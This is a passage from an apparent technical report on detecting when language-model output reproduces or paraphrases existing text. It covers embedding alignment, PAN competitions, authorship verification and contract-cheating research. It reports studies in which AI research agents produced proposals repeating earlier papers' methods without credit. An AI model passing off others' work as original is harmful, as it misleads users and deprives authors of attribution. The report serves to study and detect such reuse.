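The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for the size of the numbers. The maximum score is 1. With many embedding models, even unrelated texts score well above 0, so an examiner can't interpret a similarity of 0.8 without knowing what other pairs of texts score.

The procedure has five steps:

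1. Cut every document in the collection into passages and store an embedding of each.
2. Use each sentence of the answer as a separate query, and retrieve the passages closest to it in meaning. Run a keyword search for the same sentence.
3. Keep the documents that rank high for several different sentences.
4. Compare every sentence of the answer with every sentence of those documents, and keep the pairs above a chosen similarity.
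5. Join neighbouring pairs into longer passages and read them side by side.

The following example uses an invented local history as the source and invented similarity scores. Suppose that all other pairings of these sentences score about 0.4 and that the examiner keeps pairs above 0.7.

| Source | Answer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The Harrow Street ferry carried 412 passengers on its first day, most of them dockers. | On the day it opened, the ferry at Harrow Street took 412 people across, largely dock workers. | 0.88 |
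| Takings fell once the footbridge opened in 1931, because the walk was free and took only six minutes. | A free footbridge, just six minutes on foot, drained its income from 1931. | 0.79 |
| The company kept the boat running for the mail contract alone. | After that, only a contract to carry the post kept the service alive. | 0.74 |

The two texts never share more than two words in a row, so a search for eight-word or even three-word matches would find nothing. Alignment pairs all three sentences. Their shared order is weak evidence of borrowing because it is chronological, and any writer might use it. The 412 passengers and the six-minute walk are stronger evidence. If the town's records show that the bridge opened in 1932, the texts' shared mistake about the date is stronger evidence than either detail.

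In real cases, reworded text often doesn't match its source one to one. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) distinguishes merging, in which one reworded paragraph draws on several source paragraphs, from expanding, in which one source paragraph becomes several. An alignment program that matches each sentence to only one other will miss part of the borrowed text in both cases.

### Two competitions in finding reworded papers

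PAN, a long-running series of text analysis competitions, revived its plagiarism task in 2025 to test detection of text that language models had reworded. To make the data, Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025, *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*) paired scientific papers with the papers closest to them in meaning. They used one of three open models to reword paragraphs from the first paper in each pair, then replaced paragraphs in the second with the reworded text. The final set had 78,038 pairs, including some without plagiarism.

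Competitors received both papers and had to match the copied paragraphs to their originals, so the task tested alignment but not retrieval. Linq, an embedding model the organizers added as a comparison, did best. It found 82% of the plagiarized text, and 58% of the text it flagged was plagiarized. The corresponding figures for the highest-scoring of the four teams were 50% and 48%. A program from 2012 that searched for shared n-grams found only 8% of the plagiarized text.

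On an older PAN dataset, the n-gram program found 35% of the plagiarized text, and 99% of what it flagged was plagiarized. The three 2025 entries that the organizers reran on the same data found 10% or less. A similarity threshold that works on one kind of text can therefore fail badly on another, so an examiner should set it using texts similar to the answer being tested.

The organizers acknowledged that people don't normally plagiarize by swapping paragraphs into somebody else's finished paper. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the next competition, in which the organizers used four open models to merge two to four related papers into a new one. Competitors had to find the sources among 100,000 papers. The ranking score below runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the sources, especially those that contributed most,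 are near the top of the list.

| Method | Sources in the top 10 | Sources in the top 100 | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning team, JLP | 85.4% | 96.3% | 0.799 |
| BM25 keyword search | 57.7% | 78.2% | 0.553 |
| Linq embeddings | 44.5% | 72.6% | 0.391 |
| Matching numbers only | 17.0% | 22.0% | 0.184 |

BM25 is a decades-old formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. In a collection of 100,000 papers, its usual weighting makes a word that occurs in ten papers count about 13 times as much as a word that occurs in half of them. Unlike the n-gram program, BM25 doesn't need the shared words to be in a row. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute its good results to the specialized vocabulary of physics and computer science, which often survives heavy rewording. BM25 might do much worse on essays or travel writing.

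JLP combined BM25 with embeddings and searched for each sentence separately. Single sentences worked better as queries than any longer passage, including the whole paper. This makes sense for a text with several sources, because a long query mixes them together.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well the methods work. The organizers began with 898 usable papers and kept 200, favouring those that still contained traces of their sources. Even so, every method failed on one paper, which was about digital health tools, while its supposed sources were about turning stories into video and a type of image-recognition model. The model seems to have generated unrelated text instead of using the sources it was given. The competition measured how often methods miss a source, but not how often they wrongly flag original text, because every test paper was supposed to have sources.

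### People and commercial detectors

Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, reports that trained models identified machine-paraphrased plagiarism better than people did. On Wikipedia text, the models were right 89.6% of the time and people 78.4%. On scientific papers, the figures were 66.5% and 55.7%, so people did little better than chance.

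In an experiment published in 2022 and included in the dissertation, Wahle and three colleagues asked 105 people to distinguish original passages from versions reworded by two language models, T5 and GPT-3. On average, they were right 53% of the time. In related work on older paraphrasing software, Wahle's group found that the commercial text-matching products Turnitin and PlagScan missed much of the reworded text.

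T5 and GPT-3 date from 2019 and 2020, so these numbers are outdated. The experiments also tested whether a machine had reworded a passage, not where the passage came from. An examiner checking a chatbot's answer already knows that a machine wrote it. A tool that detects machine-written text can't distinguish an answer that paraphrases a source from one that doesn't.

### Research proposals that experts traced to earlier papers

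A model can also keep an idea but change its vocabulary, so that even a keyword search won't find the source. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, had 13 experts look for the sources of 50 AI-written research proposals. They generated 36 of the proposals with an AI research agent and took the other 14 from examples in earlier papers about such agents. They told the experts to presume plagiarism and search for it, and the search often took more than an hour per proposal.

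The experts scored each proposal from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (a method that matched existing work step for step). A score of 4 meant that a significant part came from a few earlier papers. For scores of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. On this basis, they counted 12 of the 50 proposals (24%) as plagiarized, or 18 (36%) including cases they couldn't verify. In one of these proposals, "resonance graph" was a new name for a weighted graph of similar answers in an earlier paper.

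To test automated detectors, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write 480 proposals that each deliberately plagiarized one paper. Language models detected about 89% of these when given the source, and 51% to 69% when they had to find it with an academic search engine. Turnitin and OpenScholar, a system for searching scientific literature, detected none. Finding the source was harder than recognizing the plagiarism, so an examiner who suspects a borrowed idea should search for descriptions of the method in several vocabularies, including the plainest.

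The paper's peer reviewers objected that the experts hadn't examined any human-written proposals for comparison, that 40 of the 50 proposals came from one research agent, and that an instruction to presume plagiarism could make people see it where there was none. Gupta and Pruthi replied that looking for plagiarism is like looking for bugs in software, in that people find more when they expect them, and someone can then confirm each one. They also searched published peer reviews of human-written papers from four conferences and found that 0.8% to 6.3% of the papers had drawn serious complaints of this kind.

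That comparison is weaker than it looks. The conference reviewers hadn't been told to presume plagiarism, and Gupta and Pruthi argue that experts overlook it without that instruction. Some of the gap between 24% and 6.3% must therefore reflect how hard people looked. The sample also wasn't random. Each of 12 experts chose three proposals out of five, and Gupta had already found substantial overlap in six of ten published examples that counted towards the total. The study gives good evidence that AI-written proposals sometimes repeat other people's methods without credit, but 24% is not a reliable estimate of how often they do.

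The team behind the AI Scientist, a system whose output was among the examples, responded that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions that human authors commonly make. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether a particular proposal should have cited its source.

High novelty ratings from experts don't establish that better research agents copy less. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), six experts rated plans from more elaborate agents, with average novelty scores of 4.00 out of 5 in AI and in climate research and 3.20 in chemistry and biotechnology, but nobody searched for the plans' sources. In Gupta and Pruthi's study, experts had also rated some of the proposals as novel before anyone looked for the originals.

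### Asking a language model whether an idea is new

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested how well language models judge whether an idea is novel, using submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They kept papers whose reviewers agreed about originality and whose ratings were near the top or bottom of their field, so these should have been easy cases. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 61 and 81 on macro-F1, which averages performance on novel and unoriginal ideas and has a maximum of 100.

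The models' verdicts depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In one test, the models had to choose the more novel of two ideas, one from a highly rated paper and one generated by AI. Removing a sentence about human reviewers from the prompt changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs, so an examiner who asks only once could get either answer.

Giving the models related papers to read helped little and sometimes made them perform worse. In one case, reviewers had praised an idea that combined two known concepts, and the model's initial assessment matched theirs. After it was given a paper on each concept, it dismissed the combination as unoriginal because both parts already existed. A newer model with unlimited web search scored 78 on a mixture of human and AI-generated ideas, 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five retrieved abstracts. The newer model also cost ten times as much.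 Two specialized novelty checkers did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

A convincing explanation doesn't make a model's judgment of novelty more reliable. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) compared models with human experts on 1,381 research ideas. The models' written reasons closely resembled the experts', but their novelty scores differed considerably. The models avoided rating any idea as completely unoriginal or highly novel.

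Newer models may well judge novelty better. But even a correct verdict of "not novel" wouldn't show that an idea was reproduced without attribution, because an obvious combination of common techniques may have no particular source. A model is more useful for suggesting papers to check, because the examiner can see whether each one contains the idea without relying on the model's judgement.

### Comparing with independently written texts

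False alarms occur mainly because two texts on the same subject resemble each other even if neither writer saw the other's work. Any history of the Harrow Street ferry, for example, would mention the footbridge. In 18,939 pairs of papers in the 2025 PAN data, a model had reworded some of one paper's own paragraphs and taken nothing from the other, so Greiner-Petter and colleagues counted any match in those paragraphs as a false alarm. A detector using embeddings from Llama 3.3 flagged these paragraphs about twice as often as it flagged plagiarized ones. The organizers think this happened because they had chosen each pair of papers to be similar in meaning.

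Fields can also share habits that have no single source worth crediting. Paulson (2026), in *Plagiarism in the age of AI*, recalls that many papers on software verification opened with the same three items: a flaw in Intel's Pentium chip, the crash of the Ariane 5 rocket, and Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never prove their absence. An answer that began the same way would match all of those papers without being traceable to any one of them, though a quotation from Dijkstra should still be credited to him.

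Searching a large collection makes coincidences more likely. If one unrelated paper in 10,000 reached the examiner's similarity threshold by chance, a search of 100,000 papers would turn up about ten such papers even for a completely original answer. The best match will nearly always look impressive because the search selects for similarity.

To judge whether a match suggests copying, the examiner can run independent texts through the same search as controls. Good controls cover the same subject at about the same length and come from writers who couldn't have seen the suspected source, for instance because they wrote before it appeared. Answers from a model trained before the source appeared, with web search off, are especially useful because they also resemble the suspect answer in style. The examiner records the best match for each control, excluding copies of the control itself and later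 works that draw on it. An original answer would score higher than all of 99 comparable controls only about one time in a hundred.

A high score still doesn't show which text the answer drew on. The examiner should next look for details that the answer shares with the suspected source but not with the controls. If only one history of the ferry gives the answer's figure of 412 passengers, that figure is worth following up, though the answer and the history may both have taken it from an older report.

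To check whether an argument was borrowed, an examiner can list its steps in plain language and ask what else the writer could have done at each one. A shared choice is stronger evidence of copying when there were more good alternatives. The proof that GPT-5 gave Guruswami and Gopalan, like Alon's, requires an even number of points to rule out single points, which contain no lines. A mathematician could instead have used a related theorem to show that there are too many solutions for them all to be single points. Because this gives a slightly weaker bound, a good mathematician might choose the even-number requirement without having read Alon, so the shared step is only modest evidence of copying.

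## What authorship verification can show about a model's output

A copied passage may keep its author's style even when nobody can find the original, perhaps because it is behind a paywall. Authorship verification uses style to decide whether two texts have the same author. Linguists have applied it to disputed novels, ransom notes and phishing emails. In a chatbot's answer, it might show that one passage reads like a particular essayist, or unlike the paragraphs around it.

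### Counting small habits

Most methods start by counting things writers do without much thought. Function words, such as "of", "but" and "which", hold sentences together and depend little on the subject. In 1963 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used 70 of them to work out whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote twelve disputed *Federalist Papers*. A combination of words can settle such a question even when no single word does. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, describes how twelve ordinary items, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", together linked the Unabomber's manifesto to the writings of Ted Kaczynski.

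Burrows's Delta measures the distance between two texts by comparing how often they use common words. For each word, it calculates how many standard deviations each text's frequency lies above or below the average for a whole collection. It then averages the differences between the two texts. In *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?*, Suddaby and Ross (2026) tested Delta on books of known authorship by the Shelleys and other writers, and it attributed all but one correctly. It attributed Thomas Love Peacock's *Maid Marian* to Sir Walter Scott, perhaps because both men wrote about medieval England.

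Other methods count character n-grams, which are runs of a few letters, spaces and punctuation marks. These capture spelling, word endings and punctuation as well as function words, but they also reflect the text's topic. *Grammar as a behavioral biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "f th", which occurs in both "if the" and "grief therapy". Two articles about grief therapy might therefore seem to have the same author. The program POSNoise reduces this problem by replacing most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with part-of-speech labels before the n-grams are counted.

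### The impostors method

Any two texts resemble each other somewhat, so an examiner needs to know how much resemblance to expect between texts by different authors. Moshe Koppel and Yaron Winter's impostors method (2014) uses texts by other people, the impostors, for comparison. In each round, a program picks a random subset of textual features and of impostors, then checks whether the questioned text is closer to the suspected author's writing than to any of those impostors. The score is the share of rounds in which it is closer. A resemblance that depends on one or two odd features will disappear in the rounds that leave them out.

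Here is a miniature version with four words, one impostor and invented counts per 1,000 words:

| Word | Questioned passage | Suspected author | Impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| which | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| but | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| of | 30 | 33 | 38 |
| that | 12 | 10 | 14 |

One way to measure similarity is to take the smaller of the two texts' counts for each word, add these up, and divide by the sum of the larger counts. Suppose each round uses two of the four words. With "which" and "of", the passage's similarity to the suspected author is (8 + 30)/(9 + 33), or 0.90, and its similarity to the impostor is (4 + 30)/(9 + 38), or 0.72, so the passage is closer to the suspected author in that round. With "but" and "that", it is closer to the impostor, by 0.85 to 0.84. The passage is closer to the suspected author with five of the six possible pairs of words, so over 100 random rounds the suspected author's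 score would be about 0.83.

Real tests use hundreds of features or more. Suddaby and Ross ran 100 rounds on *Frankenstein*, using half the features and half the impostors each time. Mary Shelley scored 1, her husband Percy scored 0, and her father, William Godwin, scored at most 0.07. They also tuned two cut-offs for their collection. When they counted whole words, a score below 0.20 ruled an author out, a score above 0.78 confirmed the author, and scores in between were inconclusive. An examiner would have to set new cut-offs for chatbot answers, using cases where the author is known.

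The choice of impostors can decide the result. Nini and colleagues cite tests on chat logs in which the method was 92% accurate when the impostors were other chat logs. Accuracy fell to 74% with blogs as impostors and to 54%, little better than guessing, with business emails or academic articles. If none of the impostors is in the right genre, the method can pick the suspected author just because their writing is. An examiner testing a chatbot's answer should therefore include other answers from the same model among the impostors, so that the test doesn't leave out the most likely author.

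### Style embeddings and probabilities

A program can also learn which features matter. A style embedding model works like the embedding models that find paraphrases, except that it is trained to give similar lists of numbers to texts by the same author, whatever the topic. Comparing two texts this way is fast, but it doesn't show which writing habits produced the match, so the result is hard for anyone else to check.

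Another family of methods measures how well a language model predicts the questioned text after learning an author's habits. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch, one for each of eight novelists, and tested them on books left out of training. The model trained on the right author always predicted the book best. But each model needed about 643,000 tokens of its author's prose, or several novels' worth. When the researchers hid everything except function words, the models reliably learned the habits of only five of the eight novelists.

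LambdaG, Nini and colleagues' method, can work with much less text. It applies POSNoise, then builds a simple statistical model of the suspected author's grammar and 100 more from random samples of other people's sentences. For each word or label in the questioned text, it divides the probability under the suspected author's model by the probability under each of the others, takes the logarithm and averages the 100 results. If the author's model gives "but" a probability of 0.12 after a comma and the other models give it 0.04, that word adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the score. A word that is half as likely under the author's model as under the others subtracts about 0.7. A positive total favours the suspected author, and the examiner can see which words contributed most.

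Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, use a large language model that already exists. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask a model to rewrite both texts in a neutral style.
2. Show a model the neutral and original versions of the first text, followed by the neutral version of the second, and compute the probability it gives to the second text's actual wording.
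3. Repeat this with examples by other writers in place of the first text, and subtract the result.

If the first text makes the second one easier to predict than the other examples do, the two probably share an author.

This method has a weakness that matters most for reproduced text. If the scoring model has memorized the questioned passage, it will predict nearly every word correctly whichever example it sees. The subtraction then leaves almost nothing, so a real match can look like no match. The examiner should use a scoring model that is unlikely to have memorized the passage, usually a smaller one. LambdaG avoids the problem because it builds its models from the examiner's own collection.

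### Accuracy by length, subject and date

Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026), in *AuthBench*, tested 50 methods on texts in ten languages. They report the equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where a method wrongly matches different authors as often as it misses a true match. They also tested whether a method could find an author by ranking about 21,800 texts by similarity to the questioned one. These are the best results at each length:

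| Length of text, in tokens | Equal error rate | Same author among the five nearest texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10.4% | 18.7% |
| 11–100 | 7.8% | 22.0% |
| 101–500 | 6.0% | 43.9% |
| Over 500 | 4.8% | 54.3% |

The error rates make verification look easier than it is. Huang and colleagues compared each text with texts by all the other authors, so most of the different-author pairs would have been in different languages, and a program can tell a Korean post from a French one with little information about style.

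The last column shows that even with long texts, the best method often failed to put the right author in its top five. At a false-match rate of 5%, comparing one passage with 20,000 other authors would produce about 1,000 wrong matches. Style can help an examiner assess a suspected author, but it's a poor way to search for a source.

Tests on more similar texts give a better idea of real conditions. *When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) used stories, reviews and forum posts from a German fan-fiction website. It reports F1, a score that combines the share of claimed matches that are correct with the share of true matches found. Half of the main test pairs were true matches, so a program that claimed a match every time would have scored 0.67. The best verifiers scored 0.89 on reviews, 0.80 on stories and 0.78 on forum posts. A verifier trained on stories or forum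 posts scored about 0.2 lower when tested on reviews.

People's styles also change with time. The F1 score was 0.90 for pairs of reviews written within a year of each other and 0.69 for pairs written nine to ten years apart. An examiner who suspects that a passage comes from a 2012 essay should therefore compare it with what the essayist wrote around 2012.

A change of subject can be mistaken for a change of author. Miralles-González and colleagues tested several methods on pairs of neighbouring paragraphs from Reddit, which PAN had collected for its style-change competitions. The best F1 score was 84% on the 2024 set where a change of subject could reveal a change of author, and 69% on the hardest set, where PAN had controlled for subject. Systems trained for the competition might do better, but some of the success on the easier set evidently came from the paragraphs' subjects.

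### Three questions about an answer

An examiner can ask whether a passage matches the model's usual style, whether it matches a suspected author's, and whether the style changes partway through the answer. If the methods worked perfectly, they would give the following results.

| Question | Texts for comparison | Verbatim copy | Light paraphrase | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage match the model's usual style? | Original answers from the same model to similar prompts | No | Partly | Yes |
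| Does it match a suspected author's style? | The author's other work in the same genre and period, plus impostors | Yes | Weakly | No |
| Does the style break within the answer? | The rest of the answer, plus original answers to set a threshold | Yes, at both ends | Perhaps | No |

In practice, each "yes" and "no" has other possible explanations.

### Does the passage read like the model?

Chatbots have recognizable styles. According to the research that Mikros reviews, their default prose is close to an average of their training data, and its grammar is more regular than people's. One classifier could even distinguish between computer programs written by models as similar as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with more than 97% accuracy. But the difference from human writing may be shrinking. In a Japanese study, OpenAI's o1 wrote more like people than the earlier GPT-4o did.

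The comparison answers should come from the same version of the model, with the same settings, and be of the same kind and length as the questioned passage. Questions about invented towns or companies are a good way to get them, since the model will have little published text to copy. The prompts must also ask for the same style of writing, because a Victorian ghost story won't resemble a model's usual explanations of tax law even if the story is original.

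AI-text detectors are already trained to separate human prose from machine prose, so if one labels part of a chatbot's answer as human, the model may have copied that part. *StylOch at PAN* (Ochab, Matias and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2025 competition in which the best detector mislabelled 0.6% of human texts and 1.8% of machine texts. A simple word-frequency baseline mislabelled about 10% of each.

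A detector used this way flags human text instead of machine text, so the 1.8% becomes its false-positive rate. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 passages are copied from human authors. The best detector would label about 99 of those as human, along with about 178 that the model wrote, so only 36% of its flags would be correct. This assumes that the detector works as well on these passages as it did in the competition, where the training texts averaged about 620 words. Most of the copied book passages in the ChatGPT logs were far shorter.

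Disguising a text's style also lowers accuracy. The detector that Ochab and colleagues entered had 88% accuracy on the main test set but about 63% on texts that other researchers had altered to evade detection. Detectors that rely on how predictable a text is have particular difficulty with memorized passages. A famous speech is highly predictable to a model that has memorized it, so the detector may label it as machine-written even though a person wrote it.

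A match with the model's usual style doesn't show that a passage is original either, because some sources read like chatbot prose. Explanatory writing, where Aerni and colleagues found the most overlap with web text, tends to be neutral, tidy and impersonal, so style is likely to be least helpful for detecting copying there.

### Does it read like the suspected author?

When a model copies a passage exactly, the usual accuracy figures for human writing apply. A verifier analyzes only the words, so it gives the copy the same score as the printed original, provided both are the same length. The examiner must exclude the suspected source from the comparison texts, or the verifier will count shared sentences as shared style.

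If the examiner has the suspected source, text matching is quicker and far more convincing than authorship verification. Verification is useful when the examiner can't get the source but can get other work by the same person. For instance, a columnist might write a subscriber-only newsletter and also publish free essays. If a model's answer contains a page that sounds like the columnist, the examiner can compare it with the essays. A clear match would be a good reason to ask the columnist to look at the page.

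For authorship verification to work, a reproduced passage would need to fill most of a page. Koppel and Winter got useful results with texts of about 500 words, a length that Nini and colleagues describe as challenging. A few dozen words contain too few function words to establish a pattern. Many sources, including papers with several authors, heavily edited news reports and Wikipedia articles, also lack a single author's style.

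Small edits can leave the evidence for authorship verification intact. The near-verbatim version of the town-planning sentence in the first section keeps the original's structure and nearly all of its function words. A real paraphrase in the model's own style usually rebuilds the grammar, which leaves little evidence for authorship verification, even if enough keywords remain for a search to find the source.

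### Does the style break?

Intrinsic plagiarism detection looks for borrowed text without using outside sources. A program moves a window through the document, profiles each stretch and compares it with the rest. A copied paragraph in the middle of an answer should differ from the paragraphs before and after it, which should resemble each other.

The windows are necessary because a test on a whole document can miss a short insertion. Charles Robinson, whose work Suddaby and Ross cite, concluded from the manuscripts that Percy Shelley contributed at least 4,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 72,000 words of *Frankenstein*. That is about one word in sixteen, yet Percy scored 0. A chatbot's answer with one copied paragraph in sixteen could likewise pass as the model's own work. Shorter windows make the copied paragraph easier to isolate but give the program less text to analyze.

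False alarms add up over a long answer. An answer of ten paragraphs has nine paragraph boundaries where the style could change. If a test wrongly reports a change at 10% of boundaries, and the errors are independent, about 61% of entirely original answers of this length will have at least one false alarm. The results on Reddit paragraphs about a single subject suggest that the real rate would be higher than 10%.

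A chatbot's style can also change within an answer for reasons other than copying. An answer might open with a chatty summary, move on to a formal proof and end with a list of tips. When Kiefer and colleagues plotted authors' style profiles, the profiles grouped mainly by genre, even though the same people had written in all three genres. The examiner should therefore compare proofs with proofs and lists with lists. If the model copied the whole answer from one source or reworded everything into a uniform style, there may be no change in style to find. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) point out in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* that blending several people's writing can hide what each of them contributed.

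Still, an examiner can use an unexplained break to choose which paragraph to search for first. If the search finds nothing, the break alone is not enough to support an accusation.

### Recitation and imitation

Suppose a user asks a model for an essay in the style of a living columnist, and the result is very convincing. The model may have reproduced something the columnist wrote, or it may have written a new essay in the columnist's style. Authorship verification could distinguish between these cases if it usually accepts the columnist's real passages and usually rejects imitations.

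*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) provides the best evidence that imitations fail. Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in that person's style. They tried four kinds of prompt, from a single instruction to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and versions and voted on the best. They then used six verification methods, including LambdaG and a version of the impostors method, to compare the results with the person's real writing.

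The methods rejected most of the imitations, and the elaborate prompts worked no better than the simple one. Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected texts by other people. On the emails, LUAR, a style embedding model, had a 69% higher rate of correct rejections for imitations than for other people's texts. Zeng and Nini think this is partly because GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary, whereas people repeat their favourite words and phrases. LambdaG and the impostors method did slightly worse on imitations than on other people's texts, and one neural method, AdHominem, often gave an undecided result.

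Mikros found something similar with literary authors. GPT-4o's imitations of a given writer resembled one another but remained distinguishable from the writer's real work.

These results are encouraging for identifying recited text, since an exact recitation keeps the author's own repetitions. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well imitate people better. Zeng and Nini also didn't test fine-tuned models. They sensibly avoided famous writers, partly because a model may have memorized their work, but this leaves out the writers a model is most likely to recite. When a model writes in the style of such writers, its output can combine imitation and recitation. The fine-tuned models in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, described earlier, produced new prose mixed with long runs of memorized text.

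The more often imitations pass the verifier, the less a match should change the examiner's mind. Suppose a verifier accepts 85% of an author's real passages and 10% of a model's imitations. If recitation and imitation seemed equally likely beforehand, a match raises the probability of recitation from 50% to 89%. If only one such passage in 20 is recited, a match raises it from 5% to 31%. The calculation also assumes that the model either recited the author or wrote the imitation itself, but it might have copied a human parodist.

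### An experiment on recited passages

No published study appears to have tested authorship verification on passages that a model is known to have regurgitated. Exact copies hardly need testing, since they score the same as the originals. It is still unknown how much rewording it takes to remove an author's style, and whether a verifier can find a recited passage inside an otherwise original answer.

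An experiment could answer both questions if the researchers controlled what the model memorized, as the *Hubble* project did by inserting chosen passages into its training data. It might go like this:

1. Recruit 100 little-known essayists who agree to take part, and collect several essays from each that have never been online.
2. Train an open model on some of the essays, repeated often enough for the model to memorize them, and keep the others out of its training.
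3. Have the model recite the memorized essays, then reword them lightly and heavily. Also have it imitate each essayist on the same subjects and answer ordinary questions about them.
4. Cut all of these texts, and the essays kept out of training, to 50, 150 and 500 words. Test each extract alone and inside an ordinary answer.
5. Set the thresholds using a separate group of authors, so that the verifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary answers. Then run the test without changing them.

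Testing a verifier on many authors matters more than testing it on many passages, because it might do very well on one writer with an unusual style and fail on everyone else. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with textbook prose, which is closer to how a chatbot usually writes.

If the verifier accepted recited passages about as often as it accepted the essays kept out of training, but accepted few imitations, examiners could use it to tell recitation from imitation at that length. The lightly reworded passages would show where the method stops working. Existing results suggest it would do fairly well on 500 words of exact or nearly exact text and badly on 50 words or a thorough paraphrase, but nobody has measured where it becomes unreliable between those points.

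### Who wrote the words and who had the idea

Even a perfect verifier would identify only who wrote the words. If every sentence of GPT-5's version of Noga Alon's proof matched GPT-5's usual style, that would be evidence against verbatim copying, but the argument could still have come from Alon. A match with Alon's style wouldn't prove that he devised the argument either, because mathematicians often write up other people's proofs.

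## What carries over from detecting contract cheating

Universities have long had to work out whether students wrote what they submitted, and an examiner of language models can borrow some of their methods. A bought essay is usually written to order, so text matching finds nothing and investigators look for a mismatch between the essay and the student. Text that a model regurgitates, however, has a source that an examiner can in principle find.

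Juola (2017), in *Detecting Contract Cheating via Stylometric Methods*, distinguishes copied work, which is suspiciously similar to something else, from bought work, which is suspiciously unlike the student's other work. Juola also shows why text matching fails on independently written work. Two strangers, a 29-year-old man and an 11-year-old girl, wrote instructions for making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. More than three-quarters of the girl's words had a counterpart in the man's version, but the two versions never shared three words in a row.

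### What markers notice

Markers rarely notice bought work unless told to look for it. In one study, markers graded 26 bought history assignments without suspecting contract cheating. In another, ten markers graded two bought assignments and missed both. In *Can markers detect contract cheating?*, Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018) instead asked seven experienced markers to find the six bought assignments in a bundle of 20.

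They followed this with *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (2018). Fifteen markers from four subjects each judged 20 assignments, attended a three-hour workshop and then judged 20 more. At the workshop, the markers debated the assignments that had caused the most mistakes and then learned which ones had been bought.

| Markers | Bought work they found | Genuine work they wrongly flagged |
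|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 7 markers | 62% | 4% |
| Second study, 15 markers, before the workshop | 58% | 17% |
| Second study, after the workshop | 82% | 13% |

The improvement in finding bought work was statistically significant, but the drop in false positives wasn't. Results also varied a lot by subject. The two marketing markers found a third of the bought work before the workshop and all of it afterwards.

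After the workshop, 73% of the markers' flags were correct, but 30% of the assignments in each bundle were bought. If only 3% had been bought, the trained markers would catch about 25 of the 30 bought assignments in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 126 others, so only 16% of their flags would be correct.

The assignments were anonymous, so the markers couldn't compare them with earlier work by the same student. They presumably relied on how well each assignment fitted the task. Advice from Deakin University (2018), where the researchers worked, gives the example of contract cheating sites that used medical theories of development when asked for psychological ones.

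The most useful finding for someone examining a model's answers is that detection depends heavily on being told to look. Gupta and Pruthi's experts likewise found copied research ideas after being told to presume plagiarism, so a referee who has raised no concern about a proof may never have considered where it came from. The workshop would also be easy to adapt. Examiners could practise on a mixture of recited and original passages from an open model before judging real cases.

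Dawson and Sutherland-Smith then worked with an employee of the text-matching company Turnitin to test an early version of its Authorship Investigate tool, which compares a submission with the student's previous work. Twenty-four experienced markers judged bundles of 20 assignments, six of them bought, and could change their decisions after reading the tool's report. Their accuracy at detecting the bought work rose from 48% to 59%, with no significant difference in false positives. Some of the gain may have come from a second look, since the markers judged the same assignments twice. Turnitin paid the study's direct costs, though everyone had agreed beforehand to publish the results whatever they were.

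### Student style as a baseline

Juola proposes comparing each new paper with the student's earlier ones, using classmates' papers as the impostors. The proposal is sensible, but he reports no accuracy figures for student work.

Ison (2020), in *Detection of Online Contract Cheating Through Stylometry*, tested three free programs, whose average accuracy ranged from 33% to 88.9%. The test texts were 500-word blocks from aviation journal articles by one known author and several others. The best program, JStylo, was right in 83.3% of cases when the test included a block by the known author. Another, JGAAP, scored at most 25% on a similar test until Ison changed its settings, after which it reached 87.5%. Choosing settings after seeing the results makes a program look better than it would on a new case. Published academics also probably write more consistently than students. Crockett (2023),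 in *Forensic Assignment Stylometry*, points out that students are still developing their styles, across many types of assignment and often over several years.

A later paper, *Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?* (Oliveira, Mohoni and colleagues, 2025), did use student writing. It covered 506 students, most of them from an older collection of essays by Swedish learners of English. Two much smaller sets came from the University of Melbourne, one of short answers by 46 students, averaging 106 words, and one of assignments by 20 software engineering students, averaging about 1,000 words. The researchers trained a verifier on human writing, then replaced some of the questioned texts with answers by GPT-4. The verifier rejected 60.7% of GPT-4's short answers and 78.9% of its longer ones. When GPT-4 was instructed to imitate the student, the verifier rejected more of its answers (73.8%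 and 80%), partly because GPT-4 exaggerated the student's habits.

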